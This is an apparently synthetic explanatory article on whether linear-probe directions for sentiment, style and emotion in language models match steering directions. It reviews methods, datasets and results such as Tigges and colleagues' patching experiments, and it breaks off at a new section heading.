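# Linear probes for sentiment, style and emotion in language models, and whether steering directions match them

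## Probes, steering vectors and the three questions asked of them

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a text. If a weighted sum of those numbers separates positive reviews from negative ones, or lines of Shakespeare from modern paraphrases, the model encodes that difference in a form that is easy to read out. A steering vector is a list of numbers of the same length that researchers add to the activations while the model is running, to make the output more cheerful or more archaic, for example.

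Probes and steering vectors are both directions in the same space, and researchers who have trained a probe often steer with its weights. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that a direction that detects joy is not guaranteed to produce it, since a direction can predict a property well by using variation that is only correlated with that property. Sentiment (how favourable a text is), style and emotion are convenient test cases because labelled text is plentiful and a reader needs little training to judge whether the output has changed as intended.

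### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of it, computes something from that and adds the result back. After layer ℓ the stream is therefore a sum:

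h(ℓ) = token embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

The vector has d coordinates, where d is in the hundreds for small models and can be in the tens of thousands for large ones. Its value at a given layer and token is called an activation, written h.

Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, which is a running sum. Researchers can add a vector of their own in the same way, and later layers read it along with the rest. Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no special reason to expect any single coordinate to represent a property, so researchers look for properties in directions, which combine all the coordinates.

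A review may have a hundred tokens but only one label, so the experimenter has to combine the tokens' activations into one vector, a step called pooling. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, average over the tokens of the text, leaving out padding and special markers. Sadeghi and Becker take the last token, which is a sensible choice in models where each token can draw only on those before it, because only the last one can reflect the whole text. They also tried max pooling, which keeps the highest score that any token reaches, and found that the last token separated the labels better in all three of their models. Two probes that differ in pooling or layer are trained on different vectors.

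### Two ways to find a direction

The usual linear probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a probability:

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w·h is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d, and b is a constant that shifts the threshold. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) leave out b and scale w to length one, which gives the probe direction w/‖w‖. A classifier for six emotions instead of two sentiments has one weight vector per emotion.

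The mean difference needs no training at all. It is the average activation of one class minus the average of the other:

v = (average h over positive texts) − (average h over negative texts)

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) compute the mean difference from pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so whatever the two prompts share cancels out. Ordinary reviews are not paired this way. If the negative reviews in a collection are longer, or more often about hotels, the mean difference will partly reflect length or topic. A probe trained on the same reviews can have a different direction, because it gives less weight to directions along which texts of the same class vary widely.

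Many of the experiments use AUROC to compare directions as detectors. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two positive reviews score 3 and 1, and two negative ones score 2 and 0. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how many examples each class has. It also needs no threshold, so it works equally well for trained probes and for the mean difference, which has no threshold of its own.

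### Adding, removing and swapping

Steering replaces the activation h with

h + a·v

where v is the steering vector and a sets the strength and the sign. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, and they found that large multipliers degrade the text. A strength that is mild in one model can be ruinous in another: Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per coordinate, within each class, of about 0.01 in a Llama model and of 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. They therefore scale the push to the length of the activation itself. Khan and colleagues do the same, with pushes of 1, 2.5 and 5 per cent of that length.

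If the probe direction w and the steering vector v both have length one, adding av to the activation h changes the probe's score from w·h to w·h + a(w·v), where w·v is the cosine of the angle between them. A steering vector whose cosine with the probe direction is 0.3 therefore shifts the score 0.3 times as much as the probe direction would at the same strength a. This holds in any model, but finding out how steering changes the text a model writes requires an experiment.

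Ablation goes the other way and takes a direction out. For a v of length one,

h − (v·h)v

has no component left along v, and a probe that reads along v now returns the same score for every text. With several perpendicular directions, the experimenter subtracts each component in turn and so removes a whole subspace. Directional patching is gentler. It swaps the component along v for the one that a different input produces, for instance putting the value from "This movie was terrible" into the run on "This movie was great", and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone. All three interventions need a random-direction control, the same operation with a randomly drawn direction, because any disturbance of the activations may change the output somewhat.

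### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

All of this work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 447 papers that used the phrase in 2025 alone, and rightly criticizes the use of the phrase to mean different things.

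One disagreement is about which properties the hypothesis covers. The strong version covers every property a network uses, and it has clear counterexamples. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version covers only some properties and is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the property in a proposed counterexample.

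For sentiment and emotion, the more important disagreement is over what it means for a model to represent a property. In the weaker sense, a weighted sum of the activation predicts the property's label to within some tolerance, which is all that a probe can show. The stronger sense also requires that the property lie along one direction and that the model's later computation depend on it, so that changing the component along that direction changes the output to match. Lee and colleagues call these claims the formation and the use of a representation, and want each stated for a named model, layer, property and dataset. Their survey illustrates why the choice of property matters with a model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe told black stones from white with an accuracy of only 62 to 75 per cent, but accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the task was to tell the current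 player's stones from the opponent's. A probe can therefore fail because the experimenter has defined the property differently from the way the model encodes it.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, add to the demanding reading the condition that adding the steering vector should change only the target property. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists more conditions one might hope for, including that the direction stays the same across contexts and that the property's strength rises steadily along it. It calls the claim that all properties meet such standards almost certainly false, and cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. A direction that meets these standards only partially may still be good enough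 for steering.

There is reason to expect some connection between the two readings. Each layer begins by taking linear projections of the stream, so anything a weighted sum can recover is available to the next layer in a single step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accordingly treats linear decodability as a decent heuristic for what a downstream system can easily read out. However, the next layer may not use the information available to it.

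### How to read a cosine

Cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), is the standard measure of how closely two directions match. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, unlike in two or three, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular.

The cosine between a fixed vector and a random one in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d. If we rotate the coordinates so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random vector of length one is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. For d = 4096, a common width for models with seven or eight billion parameters, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016, and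 about 95 per cent of random pairs have a cosine within 0.031 of zero. Tigges and colleagues compared a random direction with five sentiment directions in GPT-2 small, where d is 768 and the formula gives 0.036. The cosines they report range from 0.005 to 0.024.

At d = 4096, a cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times the typical chance value, which is too large to put down to luck. But the angle between the two vectors is still about 73 degrees, and only 9 per cent of the squared length of one lies along the other. Two papers could therefore describe the same figure as "significant alignment" and "largely distinct directions", and both would be right. Even at a cosine of 0.9, the angle is 26 degrees and 19 per cent of the squared length lies in other directions.

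The 1/√d yardstick is also too lenient because it is based on random directions that are equally likely to point anywhere, while real activations tend to vary mostly within a smaller set of directions. If the effective number of directions were 100 instead of 4096, the directions for unrelated properties would typically have cosines of about 0.1. Directions computed for an unrelated property, or from the same texts with shuffled labels, are a harder and fairer comparison than random directions.

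Park and colleagues point out that training doesn't fix the cosines between directions, because it shapes a model only through its next-word probabilities. Stretching and shearing the activation space before the output step, with a compensating change to the output vectors, alters the cosines but leaves every probability the same. Two steering vectors that point the same way still do after any such change, but a probe and a steering vector may not, because the probe's weights must undergo the compensating change to give the same scores. The product w·v, the amount by which adding the steering vector v moves the score of a probe with weights w, stays the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in what representations they count as the same.

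Park and colleagues propose a different inner product, under which properties that can vary independently are perpendicular and the probing and steering representations of a property coincide. Lee and colleagues stress that the proofs cover only the last layer. Experiments, however, usually find the clearest probes and the strongest steering for sentiment in the middle layers. Most papers still use the ordinary cosine, which is a reasonable description of how two vectors lie in the coordinates the model happens to have, as long as an intermediate value isn't treated as a fact about meaning.

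### Recovery, transfer and use

The experiments address three questions: whether a probe can recover the property from the activations, whether the same direction still works on other data, and whether the model uses that direction to produce its output. A probe's accuracy on held-out examples from its own dataset answers only the first. To answer the second, the experimenter has to freeze the probe and apply it to texts from other sources, and to answer the third, the experimenter has to intervene on the model.

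Even recovery is less simple than it looks, because the probe itself can learn the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, to identify each word's part of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, which randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

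A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two did almost equally well on the real tags, but the network could have learned nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is little evidence of what ELMo encodes. This result is a large part of the argument for keeping probes linear, although the linear probe's score on the random tags shows that it also memorises a good deal.

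*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks as a way to measure selectivity. The probe it introduced scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that control tasks wrongly assume activations cannot carry the information needed to predict random labels, since activations do carry the identity of the word, which is enough to predict them.

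The control task needs some adapting for whole reviews. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) restates it as random labels on inputs. If each review occurs only once, a probe cannot apply memorised labels to new reviews, so control accuracy on held-out data is at chance. On its training data, a linear probe with more coordinates than examples can fit practically any labels, so perfect training accuracy with 2,000 reviews and 4,096 coordinates is uninformative. A more informative control would give random labels to something that many texts share, such as the business under review.

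Even if a probe passes every such check, the model may not use what the probe found. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing information from BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's last layer, projected out the directions the classifier relied on, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing an equal number of random directions.

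Removing information about coarse parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while random removal left it at 89.7, which is good evidence that the model uses this information. A linear probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85.1 per cent accuracy, against 59.3 for guessing the most common label, but removing that information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much removing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

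These figures are for words that BERT could see in its input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases begin lowered performance by 0.8 of a point, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. So the answer to "does the model use it?" can change with the task, even for the same model. Elazar and colleagues also note that if removing information at the last layer does no harm, the model may still have used it in an earlier layer.

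Results are also open to doubt when removing a property harms performance. For dependency labels, which record the grammatical link between a word and its parent in the sentence, the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions in the space. Accuracy fell to 7.1 per cent, but removing random directions also lowered it to 12.3 per cent, and the comparison shows little when so few directions remain. Removing one property can also remove others correlated with it. Finally, removing equal numbers of directions may not disturb the model equally, so some later experiments match the size of the change.

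Steering only partly tests whether a model uses a direction v. If adding v makes the output happier, the later layers respond to v, but the model may not rely on v when it processes ordinary happy text, especially if steering moves the activations to values that no real text produces. Tigges and colleagues raise this concern about their own steering test and rely more on directional patching, which takes its values from real inputs.

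### The datasets and what else they contain

Studies in this area reuse a few labelled datasets. A probe can score well on each by detecting something other than the labelled property. The last column of the table gives one likely shortcut for each dataset.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | A confound it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Customer reviews of restaurants and other businesses | Positive or negative, from the star rating | Topic: complaints about waiting and refunds, praise for food |
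| Amazon Polarity | Product reviews | Positive or negative, from the star rating | Type of product |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | Single sentences from film reviews | Human sentiment ratings for each sentence and each phrase in it; the binary form, SST-2, keeps positive and negative | Single evaluative words, such as "dull" |
| Shakespeare pairs | Lines from the plays, matched with modern English versions | Original or modern | Archaic words, such as "thou" and "hath" |
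| GoEmotions | Reddit comments | 27 emotions or neutral, from human readers | Stock phrases, such as "thanks" for gratitude |
| TweetEval, sentiment | Tweets | Positive, neutral or negative | The person or event the tweet is about |
| TweetEval, emotion | Tweets | Anger, joy, optimism or sadness | Emotion words and hashtags |
| Six-emotion Twitter set | Tweets | Sadness, joy, love, anger, fear or surprise | The emotion word itself, often right after "I feel" |

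GoEmotions often appears next to the Twitter collections, but its comments come from Reddit, and a comment can have several labels. Khan and colleagues kept only comments with exactly one label, which left 7,417 training examples for eight emotions. TweetEval is a set of separate tasks, and its sentiment and emotion datasets contain different tweets, so a result on one does not establish a result on the other. The labels in the six-emotion set come from hashtags the writers used, while those in GoEmotions come from other people who read the comments. Transferring a probe between these two datasets therefore also changes whether the labels reflect the writer's stated emotion or a reader's judgment of it.

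SST is the smallest of the sentiment collections, with 10,662 sentences by Tigges and colleagues' count. Its phrase labels make it the best one for testing whether a direction tracks meaning or vocabulary. For example, "Not too bad actually" is mildly positive but contains a negative word, so a direction that tracks only the word "bad" will misclassify it.

How much a confound matters depends on the question. It matters little for recovery, because a probe that detects "thou" does separate Shakespeare from modern English very reliably. Transfer tests should expose the confound. Moving a direction from Yelp to SST, for example, keeps sentiment but changes the topic from restaurants to films, so any part of the direction that was about food should stop helping. A comparison of probe and steering directions can miss the confound because both may contain it. If archaic words dominate the Shakespeare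 pairs, the probe and the mean difference will both pick them up, and the two directions may line up closely. Steering along either could then fill the output with "thou" and "hath", which a casual reader, or a classifier trained on the same pairs, would score as a success.

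## Film reviews: one sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges and colleagues kept most of these confounds out of their training data by writing the film reviews themselves. Every review follows one template:

*I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is*

The adjective and verb in each review express the same sentiment, either "incredible" and "enjoyed" or "horrible" and "hated". Positive and negative reviews share their subject, grammar and nearly all their words. The template stops mid-sentence because the models only continue text. After a positive review, a model that can do the task gives higher scores to next words such as "great" than to words such as "terrible". Tigges and colleagues measure this with the logit difference, which is the average raw score (logit) of five positive next words minus the average for five negative ones.

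The models come from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI. They range from 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023. The paper is still the natural starting point because it compares several ways of finding a direction and tests each by intervention, but its figures come from models far weaker than those now in use.

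### Five methods and 55 adjectives

Tigges and colleagues used 55 adjectives to find directions and kept another 30 for testing. They took the activation at the adjective, which always follows "I thought this movie was", so each adjective gives exactly one activation per layer. Each direction is therefore computed from 55 distinct examples, far fewer than the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small, and only tests on other words and texts are informative.

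Two of the five methods are the mean difference and logistic regression. A third, 2-means, groups nearby activations into two clusters and takes the difference between the cluster centres. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most. Neither 2-means nor PCA uses the labels, and both can find sentiment only because the template lets little else vary.

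Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the only method that uses the model's output. It starts from an arbitrary direction and patches activations along it between reviews with opposite sentiment. Gradient descent then adjusts the direction to increase how far patching moves the logit difference towards the opposite sentiment. DAS therefore selects a direction for its effect on the output, as one would want for a steering vector, rather than for how well it separates the labels, as logistic regression does.

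In GPT-2 small's first layer, the five directions have these cosines:

| | DAS | 2-means | Logistic regression | Mean difference | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1 | 0.726 | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.799 |
| 2-means | 0.726 | 1 | 0.794 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| Logistic regression | 0.871 | 0.794 | 1 | 0.991 | 0.902 |
| Mean difference | 0.869 | 0.831 | 0.991 | 1 | 0.946 |
| PCA | 0.799 | 0.880 | 0.902 | 0.946 | 1 |

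These cosines are all far above those with a random direction, which were at most 0.024. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the five directions are noisy approximations of a single direction. The probe and the mean difference are only 8 degrees apart, probably because 55 examples are too few for a logistic regression to capture much of how activations vary within each class, which would pull it away from the mean difference. The angle between the probe and DAS is 29 degrees, so 24 per cent of the squared length of each is perpendicular to the other. The angle between DAS and 2-means is 43 degrees, which is large for two estimates of the same direction.

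Two directions with a cosine of 0.991 can still differ in how accurately they classify words. Tigges and colleagues projected words from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, onto each first-layer direction. They took the words in the top and bottom 0.1 per cent and had GPT-4 judge from the context whether each was positive or negative. The logistic regression direction matched GPT-4's judgments 89 per cent of the time and the mean difference direction 80 per cent. (PCA scored 81, 2-means 78 and DAS 86.) People gave GPT-4's judgments only a cursory check, so the gap may be partly noise, but it is geometrically possible because a cosine of 0.991 leaves a perpendicular part of length 0.13. If a word's activation is about seven times larger along that perpendicular part than along the shared direction, both contribute equally to its score. Such a large perpendicular component is possible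 because the activations of ordinary words contain a great deal besides sentiment.

In the same test, words from the broad middle of the range were mostly neutral, with positive and negative words only towards the ends. If the direction measured only sentiment, and did so by degrees, the words would change more steadily from negative to positive. Tigges and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of superposition, in which a model represents more properties than the space has dimensions, so unrelated properties add small amounts to the score.

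### New words and negated words

The 2-means direction from the adjectives also classified all the verbs correctly in layers 1 to 9 of GPT-2 small, though the template uses only eight verbs. Adverbs were harder. They were tested in a new sentence about a traveller who walked to a destination in a certain manner and "felt very" something. In GPT-2 medium, accuracy on the adverbs was about 50 per cent (chance) in the first few layers, rose to 94.7 per cent at layer 11, and fell back to 50 per cent by layer 24, the last. A direction in the first layers can evidently separate good adjectives from bad ones without working for other kinds of words.

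Negation tests whether the direction tracks more than vocabulary. In "You never fail", "fail" is negative but the sentence is not. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 negated examples and compared the component along each direction at the negated word in the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small. The component changed sign in 100 per cent of cases for logistic regression, 96 per cent for each of DAS and 2-means, 89 per cent for the mean difference and 78 per cent for PCA. The median change was 86 per cent along the logistic regression direction and 45 per cent along the mean difference.

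The researchers traced part of the mechanism. One neuron in GPT-2 small responds to "hesitate" when a negation comes before it, and another responds strongly to "but" after "not bad". An attention head (a component that copies information from one token to another) in an early layer connects "hesitate" back to "not" in "would not hesitate", but does not connect it to "always" in "would always hesitate". These are single examples, but they show how later layers can revise the value that a word starts with. A direction that only matches a list of good and bad words in the first layer may therefore track the sentiment of phrases in later layers.

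### Patching real reviews in Pythia-1.4b

The intervention tests use a larger model, Pythia-1.4b. Tigges and colleagues patched along each direction in template reviews containing adjectives that they had not used to find it. For real text, they used SST phrases, removing the 17 per cent that Pythia-1.4b did not classify correctly. They formed 460 pairs, each with one positive and one negative phrase of the same number of tokens, and added "Review Sentiment:" after each phrase to prompt the model for a classification. They then patched along the direction in a single layer, using activations from the other phrase in the pair.

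The table gives each method's best result over all layers. A shift of 100 per cent means the logit difference reached the value the other text produces, and a flip means the verdict changed.

| Direction | Shift, template | Flips, template | Shift, SST | Flips, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
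| 2-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The direction from a probe trained on a few dozen adjectives thus changes the model's verdict on one real phrase in six, while a random direction changes fewer than one in a hundred. This is good evidence that Pythia-1.4b uses something along the probe direction, but the direction found by DAS changes three times as many verdicts as the probe's.

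Some of that gap comes from counting flips instead of measuring the size of the shift. If the scores for the two texts in a pair lie about equally far on either side of zero, a verdict flips only when the logit difference moves more than halfway from one score to the other. DAS moves it 47 per cent of the way on average, so about half the pairs flip, while the logistic regression probe moves it 31 per cent, so most pairs do not. Measured by average shift, DAS is about one and a half times as effective as the probe.

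The cosines come from the first layer of GPT-2 small, but the patching results come from whichever layer of Pythia-1.4b worked best. The probe and DAS directions could be more or less similar in Pythia, so the two tables together don't show that directions with a cosine of 0.87 differ threefold in their effect.

The patching results give little information about the angle between the probe and DAS directions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that later layers respond only to the component along a unit vector u, and that an experimenter patches along another unit vector w. If the paired texts do not differ systematically along the part of w perpendicular to u, patching along w has (w·u)² times the effect of patching along u. One factor of w·u arises because w captures only part of the relevant difference between the texts, and the other because only part of the resulting change lies along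 u. A cosine of 0.87 would then preserve 76 per cent of the effect. On SST, logistic regression achieved 66 per cent of the DAS shift, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.81, so the two directions could be nearly as close in Pythia as in GPT-2. But logistic regression can use any difference between positive and negative texts, so the texts probably do differ along the perpendicular part of w. A smaller cosine would then produce the same effect, so the directions could also be much further apart.

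DAS also has an advantage in this test because its training objective is the same operation that the test performs. Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit or push activations out of their normal range, and they cite an argument by Lange, Makelov and Nanda that patching along an optimised direction can mislead. Such a direction may combine two components. The first differs between the two texts but has no effect on later layers. The second strongly affects later layers but hardly varies in ordinary text. Swapping the value along the combined direction changes the second component, which alters the output by a route the model would not normally use.

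DAS found its direction using only the template reviews, so its success on SST is evidence against the simplest form of overfitting. When Tigges and colleagues let DAS optimise a plane or a three-dimensional subspace instead of a line, the shift on the template hardly changed, but flips on SST fell to 49.0 and 39.4 per cent. This favours a single direction and shows that DAS overfits when given more dimensions. Together, the two tables show that the probe direction affects the verdict on real reviews and that a direction optimised for that effect affects it more strongly, but they don't establish why.

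Directions from layers near the middle of the model transferred best to SST. If sentiment were only a property of the word embeddings, patching should work best in the first or last layer. Tigges and colleagues speculate that models form abstract concepts in the intermediate layers. The adverb results in GPT-2 medium fit that account.

### Sentiment at commas and names

At the last token of a review, GPT-2 small takes the sentiment directly from words such as "horrible" and "hated", but Tigges and colleagues found that it also gets the sentiment indirectly. Of the nine attention heads they identify as most important on the template, some copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", and others copy it from there to the last token. The researchers use the term summarization for this process, in which a token with no sentiment of its own stores the sentiment of what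 came before.

They also patched these heads at the adjective and verb. Swapping the full activations at those positions flipped 97 per cent of predictions, while swapping only the component along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3 per cent. The single direction therefore accounts for most of the effect, but leaves a substantial part unexplained.

Storage matters more when a text describes two people. In the second template, one person hates parties, another loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model then has to complete a phrase such as "John feels very" with "excited" or "nervous". In Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that could do this, some heads attended to the comma after "John hates parties" and wrote to the later "John" and to "feels". Other heads then passed the information from those words to the end of the text.

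Tigges and colleagues compared the stored sentiment with the original words by patching different parts of the phrase while holding the attention patterns fixed. Patching the whole phrase reduced the logit difference by 75 per cent. Patching only the words before the comma reduced it by 38 per cent, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37 per cent. In a variant with full stops instead of commas, they inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each preference. Without this padding, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 tokens of padding, it had 1.15 times the effect.

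They then tested for summarization in SST, again with Pythia-2.8b. They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing the DAS direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy to 62 per cent, while removing random directions changed it by less than one per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, which is the 76 per cent reported in the paper's abstract. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36 per cent of the same 50 points, which the abstract describes as nearly half of the 76 per cent.

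The effect of the commas looks smaller when measured by logit difference. Removing the direction everywhere reduced the logit difference by 71 per cent, while removing it only at commas reduced it by 18 per cent. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, compared with 18 points for removing only the sentiment direction there. This suggests that nearly everything the commas contribute lies along that direction.

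### Adding the direction while the model writes

To test steering, Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the opening of an enthusiastic review and added negative multiples of the sentiment direction to the first layer as it wrote the rest. GPT-4 classified the continuations, which became steadily more negative as the multiplier grew in size. At −17 they were extremely negative but not wholly incoherent. The gradual change is some evidence that the direction works as a scale, but the test covers only one prompt and one way of steering. The patching results are much stronger evidence.

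In the limitations section, the authors leave open whether they have found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component shared by several more specific directions. They suspect that it could be split further, and sentiment whose expression depends on tone is an obvious candidate for a separate direction.

### Layers and pooling in Llama models

If a model stores sentiment at commas and names, the last token may be a poor place to look for it. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) compared six pooling methods at every layer of three instruction-tuned Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained twelve types of classifier on three sets of film reviews and on the six-emotion Twitter set. The table gives the best accuracies for the 8-billion-parameter model.

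| Dataset | Best with any pooling | Best with the last token |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.05% (layer 3) | 95.33% (layer 14) |
| IMDB reviews | 95.79% (layer 4) | 92.73% (layer 11) |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 92.03% (layers 9 and 14) | 91.83% (layer 14) |
| Six emotions | 86.85% (layer 0) | 68.85% (layer 4) |

Using the last token's activations never gave the best result, though it came close on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. Most of the best results used the mean of the token activations, either alone or concatenated with the maximum and minimum of each coordinate. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token worked better than max pooling, but the two results need not conflict, because they took the maximum of the probe's scores, while Di Palma and colleagues took the maximum of each coordinate before training a classifier.

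Di Palma and colleagues conclude that positive and negative sentiment is clearest in the middle layers. This holds for the last token in all three models. With the joined vector, however, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 96.05 per cent on SST-2 at layer 3 and 95.99 per cent at layer 14, a difference of about one sentence in the test set of 1,821. The middle-layer result may therefore depend on using the last token. Attention needs several layers to bring sentiment there from the rest of the text, while pooling over all tokens can collect it in the early layers. These are also the best scores from a large search over layers, classifiers and pooling methods, so small differences between them mean little.

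For emotion, the best probe in the largest model used layer 0, where the model has combined almost no information across tokens, and it was 18 points more accurate than the best last-token probe. Taking the highest and lowest value of each coordinate across a tweet's tokens at this layer is rather like checking the tweet for particular words. In this dataset the emotion word often follows "I feel", so the result probably reflects how the tweets name emotions more than where Llama represents them.

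The pooling method also affects whether a probe can be used for steering. A linear probe on mean-pooled activations gives a direction that can be added to the residual stream, because its score on the average activation equals the average of its scores over all tokens. A probe on the joined vector has separate weights for the mean, maximum and minimum, which do not reduce to one direction. The most accurate probes in the study use the joined vector, so they have no obvious counterpart among steering vectors.

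Probes were more accurate than prompting the models directly, especially for the small model. On SST-2, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 72.1 per cent when prompted without examples, and a probe on its activations scored 94.5. For the largest model, the gap on SST-2 was under three points, but on emotions prompting scored 44.55 per cent and the probe 86.85. A probe learns from thousands of labelled texts how a dataset separates its categories, such as joy and love, and a prompt without examples doesn't provide that information. The gap is therefore an upper estimate of how much the models encode that is missing from their answers. Di Palma and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset and did not intervene on the models, so their results concern only whether sentiment and emotion can be recovered from activations.

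### Scoring literature by projection

Tigges and colleagues also projected the opening of a French *Harry Potter* onto a sentiment direction. The values in Pythia's intermediate layers looked sensible to them, but they only inspected the text by eye. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) developed this kind of projection into a tool for literary scholars who want to track gradual changes in sentiment through a story. The method, concept vector projection, takes the mean difference between positive and negative example sentences, scales it to length one, and scores a new sentence by its dot product with the result.

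Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, tested how well such a vector transfers. They used three collections of sentences that people had rated on a numerical scale. Fiction4 contains Sylvia Plath's poetry, Hemingway's prose, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales and Danish hymns from as early as 1798. EmoBank mixes letters, blogs, news, essays, fiction and travel guides, and the third collection consists of Facebook posts. For each collection, they labelled sentences positive if their rating was more than one standard deviation above the average and negative if it was more than one below, then computed the mean difference between the two groups. The table gives the rank correlation between the projected scores and the human ratings.

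| Source of the vector | Tested on Facebook | Tested on EmoBank | Tested on Fiction4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| EmoBank | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Using a vector from another collection lowers performance by at most 0.04, even between old hymns and social media. Since the mean difference is the simplest method, this is strong evidence that it can capture more than one collection's vocabulary. But the model is a multilingual encoder with 278 million parameters, trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Unlike GPT-2 and Llama, it does not generate text, so there is no output to steer, and the finding may not carry over to their residual streams.

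The same method worked less evenly for arousal, the intensity of an emotion. The correlation was 0.65 on Facebook posts and 0.36 on EmoBank. Human raters agreed closely about arousal in the Facebook posts (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) but very little in EmoBank (0.25), so the weaker EmoBank result may be due to the labels rather than the geometry.

Lyngbaek and colleagues also tested whether sentiment lies along a straight line. If it does, the average neutral sentence should fall on the line between the average negative and average positive sentences. They took the vector from the negative average to the neutral average and subtracted its component along the negative-to-positive direction. The result was not zero, so the three averages form a triangle. The sentences of Fiction4 lie along a curve, which is the "banana" in the paper's title. Projecting onto a single direction still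 ranks sentences well, but it discards whatever sets neutral sentences apart.

Tigges and colleagues had noticed something similar in the residual stream, a separate direction for whether a word is evaluative at all, good or bad. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y points to positive words and x − y to negative ones. Equally, the sum and difference of a positive direction and a negative direction give x and y. The activations alone therefore do not determine whether a model has one sentiment scale with two ends or two separate directions.

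## Yelp, Shakespeare and GoEmotions: probing and steering one model with three datasets

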